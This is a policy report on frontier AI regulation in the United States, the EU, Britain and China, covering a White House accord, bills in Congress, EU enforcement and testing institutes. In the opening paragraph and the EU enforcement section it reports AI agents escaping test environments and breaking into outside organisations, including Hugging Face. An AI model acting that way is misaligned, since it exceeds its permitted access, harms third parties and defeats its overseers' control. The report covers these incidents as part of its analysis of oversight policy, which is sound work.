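By autumn the administration was paying attention to AI systems that broke into computers without being told to, as well as to hackers using AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that sets out four layers of control and creates no new legal requirements.

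Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Five days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

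The SI Force is a committee of officials, not a regulator. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of its jobs is to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

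The accord included no dates, but the SI Force agreed on some with the six companies. The White House published these dates on 3 December through its Rapid Response account on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and they match the accord's four layers as follows.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor the model's abilities and behaviour in training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
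| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors is therefore based on a promise, since no statute or executive order requires it. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could comply by signing a contract on the last day, before any auditing has begun.

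The accord is more ambitious than the Illinois law in one respect, because its auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work, not just whether the company followed its plan. The accord's audits could also begin a year earlier. But Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted report, while under the accord auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the promises.

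They may be partly enforceable. The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceiving consumers, so it could sue a company that falsely told the public an independent auditor was checking its models. Ferguson's place on the SI Force makes such a suit at least conceivable, though it wouldn't penalize a company for a weak audit.

### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until the government approves it. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States now effectively has one. The government has set a standard for models, helps decide who gets them early and has influenced when the public gets access. A Lawfare article in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reached a similar conclusion.

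The administration says the system is voluntary. The June order rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement, the accord leaves companies to police themselves, and no published rule makes a developer wait for approval. Defenders of the administration can add that the two restrictions were short, that both involved unusually capable models, and that a government that learns of a serious threat must be able to act before Congress can pass a bill. On this view, the government's power to impose export controls in an emergency doesn't mean that every model release needs its approval.

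That reply is right about the law, because a company that releases a covered model without consulting anyone commits no offence under the June order but would under a licensing statute. It is less convincing about how companies behave. Once the government has removed one developer's models and asked another to delay, a careful company will seek approval whether or not a rule requires it. However, two cases within a month are too few to establish that every frontier release now depends on a federal decision.

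A licensing statute would normally publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions, require reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal. If the current arrangement is licensing, it has none of these protections in public view. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could name one political party, but not the other, as a "trusted partner" before an election, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, without anyone outside knowing. It offers no evidence that either has happened. The secrecy would create the same risk under a president the center trusted more.

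The arrangement is also weak as a safety measure. A developer that fears no retaliation could decline to share its model, and the NSA's threshold would not flag a model that was dangerous only in biology. CAISI could test for that, but it has no power to require access and no permanent director. The public cannot compare the government's findings with the results that companies must publish under SB 53.

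## Congress: proposals for a national testing law

No federal law on frontier models is in force. Congress could give the Commerce Department the testing powers it lacks, but as of early December 2026 there were only proposals to do so. The three most developed are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

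Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June 2026. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, which also dealt with job training, cybersecurity and fraud, was never formally introduced.

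The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrowed heavily from California's rules for frontier models. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue line for large developers. But it exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less, however powerful their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also dropped California's condition that a catastrophe must come from a "single incident". Thousands of small thefts by a model acting without human oversight could therefore have counted as a catastrophe if they added up to a billion dollars.

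The draft went furthest on outside checks. The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to audit a developer's compliance and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to a crash test and explains that CAISI would work with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk was acceptable. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

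The provision on state law was the most contentious. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could include three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. Some conservatives also disliked preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

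### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), that dealt only with frontier AI. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, another supporter, said the bill offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

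The table compares the two texts.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the revenue |
| Higher tiers | Large: more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
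| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers audit compliance and judge safeguards | Large: yearly compliance audit. Very large: also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Stopping a dangerous model | An attorney general goes to court | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order |
| State law | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Bar on new state duties covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

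The spending test narrows the gap that lets well-funded start-ups with modest revenue avoid the main duties in the state laws. Under the July bill, a company with $400 million in revenue would be a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI in the past three years. A company with rich investors but no revenue would still not count as one, because the bill requires both the revenue and the spending.

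The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment. California has no such minimum. The federal minimum would apply to the frameworks but not to the models. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

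The incident rules would give officials earlier warning than California's. Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill restored deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents, after the June draft had left it out. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that a 72-hour reporting deadline replaced the earlier 15-day one. The definition of catastrophic risk now included help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a hacker's closely directed attack on a power grid, which SB 53 might miss.

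### Verifiers and emergency orders

The July bill would require the largest developers to keep a licensed verifier who could access unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is sensible in principle but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 3 percent chance, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the model passes.

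The bill does more than Illinois to keep verifiers honest. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it has assessed fail to meet the standard, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that is lenient to keep a client therefore risks losing its whole business.

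If a model became an immediate danger, the procedure would run as follows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days.
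3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. The penalty for breaking one would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. For the bill's other main duties, the maximum would be $1 million per violation per day. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, whereas California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

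This procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did against Anthropic in June. A company would also know what it had to do to have the restriction lifted.

But the bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a great deal of control. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. The article also finds no mention of CAISI in the bill, so the new office might have to build its expertise from nothing.

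### From a freeze to a floor

The July bill replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower rule. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says this answers the complaints about the June draft.

The narrower rule still threatened the main state laws on frontier models. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as examples of the statutes the clause targets. However, the clause barred states from imposing "new" duties, and a court would have had to decide whether that wording spared existing laws.

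Trahan's November revision would set a federal minimum without overriding stronger state laws. Illinois could keep its audits, and Massachusetts could still require outsiders to test models. Trahan had moved from a broad freeze on state laws to this position in less than six months. None of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

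The bill may have lost its Republican sponsor because of the change. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Others in Washington continue to want preemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

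### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed to regulate social media.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said companies should show that they had "done their homework" before their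 systems came into wide use, and stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards.

The proposals differ most in how much they leave to the companies and their verifiers:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Against what standard | No binding federal safety standard | Approval requirement for each advanced model | Safety standards set by the government |
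| Who can block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce |

Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, so a company could not spend months using an untested model for its own research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, the victim would have a clearer claim than it has under any of the state laws on frontier models.

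SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They say no earlier bill had directly addressed such research.

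Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary of Commerce could halt models in an emergency almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would start on 1 January 2029. The July version of FRONTIER gave large developers one year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, so its duties would have started six months sooner.

Even these dates could slip, because much depends on rules that officials have not written. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

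### Other bills

Several other members of Congress want compulsory tests or emergency powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put testing in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before selling them. The Energy Department already has nuclear scientists and secure laboratories, so it might need less time to prepare than a new office in the Commerce Department.

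Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). California's SB 1047 had a similar shutdown requirement.

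Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has focused on how the administration uses its existing powers. In August he and four other Democrats, including Schiff, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging them, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

Two proposals would do much less. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorize money for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis that a president could not remove by renaming or neglecting it, but CAISI would still depend on companies' consent. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

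Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would go much further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### The case for approval before release

MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model. FRONTIER, in its July form, would let companies release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce stopped them with an emergency order. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is safe, because uncertainty or a slow official would keep the model off the market under MONITOR but not under FRONTIER.

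Supporters of licensing argue that some harms are irreversible. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them, so even an order issued the next day would be useless. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, but can't undo an attack already carried out with it. Fines don't solve this, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and the damage from an engineered pandemic could far exceed any developer's value.

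A licence would also ease the competitive pressure that Gounardes described in New York, because no developer would lose customers by testing for an extra month. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting and names CAISI as an obvious choice to do it, since the government already relies on it to evaluate models.

Whether licensing is worth the delay depends on how likely the worst harms are, so people who find them plausible will be more willing to accept it than people who think they are very unlikely. As a hypothetical example, if twelve frontier models a year each waited 30 days for approval, and each delay cost the country $100 million in lost benefits, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion over a decade. Licensing would then break even if it prevented one $12 billion disaster every ten years.

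### The case against

Delaying a model's release can reduce safety. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps hospitals and banks repair them, and while they wait for it, criminals may be using another model. Foreign developers wouldn't have to wait for an American licence before releasing their models abroad. Both points support short reviews and early access for defenders more than they support having no review.

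A more serious worry is that an official who can refuse a licence can reward friendly companies and punish critics. The Center for American Progress has raised this danger about the current informal system, and a licensing statute with proper safeguards could reduce it. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalizing what the Trump administration already does, which might be an improvement because companies would know the rules. But a president's appointees would still have many chances to misuse their power if it covered every release. They would have fewer if they could act only in emergencies and had to defend each order in court.

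The regulator may also be unable to tell whether a model is safe enough to license. Britain's AI Security Institute did not settle whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network, but an American official would have to grant or refuse a licence despite that kind of uncertainty. CAISI, already short of money, would also have to keep up with every company's frontier releases.

Setting a deadline for evaluations would not make up for a shortage of staff at CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations in which a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. It concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed agency would let models through unchecked, while without a deadline the same shortage would become an unofficial ban.

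The case for approval is therefore strongest where a mistake can't be reversed, above all when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. It is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can release it gradually and the government can order it withdrawn. None of the three leading proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, is based on that distinction.

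### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In October, Anthropic pitched Congress a confidential draft bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

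In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. He opposes a general pause, but companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

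David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had lobbied against the June executive order, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it, often used by large companies to keep out smaller rivals. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor can't. Its October draft would also have protected it from stricter state rules and from another sudden order like June's.

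But the charge doesn't fit every part of the plan. A rule against risky training would bind Anthropic before it affected most start-ups, because Anthropic trains some of the most powerful models. Congress can also set thresholds that protect small companies. The July FRONTIER Act required a verifier only for developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, but Sacks's objection is a good reason to check which companies would pay to comply with each duty and which would escape it.

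### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats retake Congress in January after the November elections, Hashim and colleagues report. This should help Trahan and Schiff, because the majority party chairs the committees, and chairs largely decide which bills get hearings and votes. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's backers, was still pushing for a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. He wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

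Democrats can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SAFE is the only one of the three leading proposals with a Republican sponsor. MONITOR may be the hardest to pass, because Trump would have to accept a law imposing the licensing requirement that his June order disclaimed.

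## The European Union, Britain, China and South Korea

Other governments have already tried some of what Congress is debating. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, and China checks generative AI services before the public can use them. Britain has a well-funded government testing institute but no law that makes companies cooperate with it. South Korea has one national law that covers both frontier models and everyday uses of AI, with very small fines.

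### The EU's lower threshold

Dunne (2026) points out in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the pattern of European product-safety law. Such laws define a product, assign responsibility for it, and require someone to check it against safety requirements before it goes on sale. Supporters argue that a fault is easier to fix before millions of people depend on the product, and that companies are better off with one European rulebook than with 27 national ones. General-purpose models fit the pattern badly because they are closer to a service than a product, so the act has a separate chapter for them.

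The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can amend the threshold without new legislation.

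These powers, which no Californian official has, would meet Newsom's objection that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one.

A low threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to show that a model was not at the frontier. As of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

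### The Code of Practice

The act gives developers of these models four main duties: to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. CSIS notes that the act's wording is broad and that a separate Code of Practice gives the details. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the act.

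*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign the code if they offer their models in the EU, and they can expect more requests for information.

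The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment before release:

1. The company identifies the model's systemic risks and works out how each could lead to harm.
2. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
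3. It compares the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests understated what the model can do or users get around the safeguards.
4. It releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and assess the model again.
5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

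As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. But a European company that releases a model after a bad result has to explain to a regulator why the risk was acceptable, and the regulator can disagree. The AI Office also sees the framework and the report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. SB 53 doesn't expressly give any California agency the right to see unredacted versions.

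The public may learn less in Europe than in California. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and reports, while companies that follow the European code must publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europe relies more than California does on the regulator, rather than on journalists, researchers and competitors, to notice a poor assessment.

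### External evaluators and their exceptions

The code requires qualified outsiders to evaluate the model itself, which no American state yet requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the access these evaluators should get, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

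A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already met the code's conditions. This spares the company from paying for the same evaluation after every small update, though a model with much stronger hacking abilities shouldn't qualify. A company can also skip outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. This exception is harder to defend, because qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for new and poorly understood risks. The company must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office.

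Industry groups objected that the requirement went beyond the act, which allows companies to do their own evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The industry groups have a point about the act's text, but a company can decline to sign the code and show compliance another way.

After release, companies must also give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with fewer safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the similar-safety exception. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

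### Manipulation and incident reports

Every company that follows the code must assess four risks. Three resemble those in SB 53: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also consider other possible harms, such as threats to fundamental rights, public health and democratic processes.

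Suppose a model could shift votes by deceiving people in millions of personal conversations. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because nobody would die and no property would be damaged. The EU would expect the model's developer to test for this ability. Such tests are difficult because researchers can't ethically try to swing a real election. A regulator that judges persuasion also has to be careful not to judge opinions. American legislators avoided both problems by limiting their laws to deaths, injuries and property damage.

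The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- **2 days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- **10 days:** a death
- **15 days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

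The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Unlike in California, the theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But a company would have ten days to report a death in Europe and only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York.

### Enforcement since August 2026

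The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in turn: demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, and requiring the company to fix a problem. In an extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a company's promises binding, so the company can't drop them later as it could its Seoul commitments.

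The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could owe more than €9 billion. The fine for refusing to provide information or access is up to 1 percent or €7.5 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size.

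The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to MLex (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies "to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

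He was responding to cases in which AI agents had broken into outside organizations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such cases. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

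The investigation may show what the act covers. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the agents' escapes. The Commission could argue that it doesn't, because the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions" and the agents hacked a real company. But that phrase seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, not accidents. The Commission could also cite the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and which covers risks during development, though a voluntary code can't extend the act.

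California's law is clearer here, because its duty to report on internal use applies whether or not a large developer ever releases the model.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for that unit. The office can probably investigate a few serious cases closely, but it would struggle to check every assessment if hundreds of models exceeded the threshold.

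The EU amended the act in 2026 but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The longer delays apply to rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, which resemble those in Colorado's law. The amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Like Colorado, the EU struggled to prepare detailed rules on AI uses in time.

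### Britain: testing without a frontier law

Britain has no general AI statute and no law requiring developers to test frontier models. Regulators apply the laws they already enforce to AI, in areas such as data protection, medicines and online safety. The government's main contribution to frontier safety is the AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

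The case for this approach is that a government needs to understand a technology before it can write good rules for it. An institute that hires researchers to test models learns what the models can do, and can change its methods in a week. Like CAISI, it can't fine anyone, so companies may be more willing to share unfinished models with it. Britain is also a fairly small market, so developers might release their models there later, or not at all, if it set demanding rules of its own.

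The institute has been unusually successful at recruiting. The experts who wrote the EU code's safety chapter praised the high pay for technical staff, quick hiring and recruiting trips to California that attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They noted that it had done this without "regulation to enforce", and told the Commission to copy its methods.

Companies choose what access to give, and some have shared unreleased models and versions without safeguards. The institute publishes some of its evaluations, along with research on general trends and free software for running tests. It withholds details that could help an attacker and does not certify models as safe. Its published work has become more important to Americans since CAISI stopped releasing reports, because many of the models the institute tests come from American companies.

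The arrangement is weak because it depends on consent, and it works best with companies that already take safety seriously. The institute can't demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. A developer with something to hide could decline a test or offer access too late for a thorough one. The institute also has good reason to avoid strong public criticism of a company, because it wants access to that company's next model.

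On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The agreement would be based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

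A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and South Korea, so an agreement there would reach nearly every leading developer. But it would need support from governments that disagree about who should check a model and why. While Britain waits for them, it relies on voluntary access.

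### China: assessment and filing before public release

China reviews generative AI services before they reach the public. Under interim measures adopted in 2023, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this rule covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registers (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

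The Chinese government argues that a popular chatbot can reach millions of people within days, so removing harmful content afterwards is too late. Carvao sees similar reasoning behind Washington's interest in testing models before release. But the Chinese government counts political dissent among the harms it wants to prevent.

Under a technical standard that China issued in February 2024, the assessment covered 31 risks in five groups. The first group was violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages the country's image. The others were discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard with broadly similar requirements has since replaced the 2024 standard.

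The provider had to check both the training data and the model's answers:

- **Training data:** staff reviewed at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 98 percent had to be acceptable.
- **Answers:** the provider put at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable.
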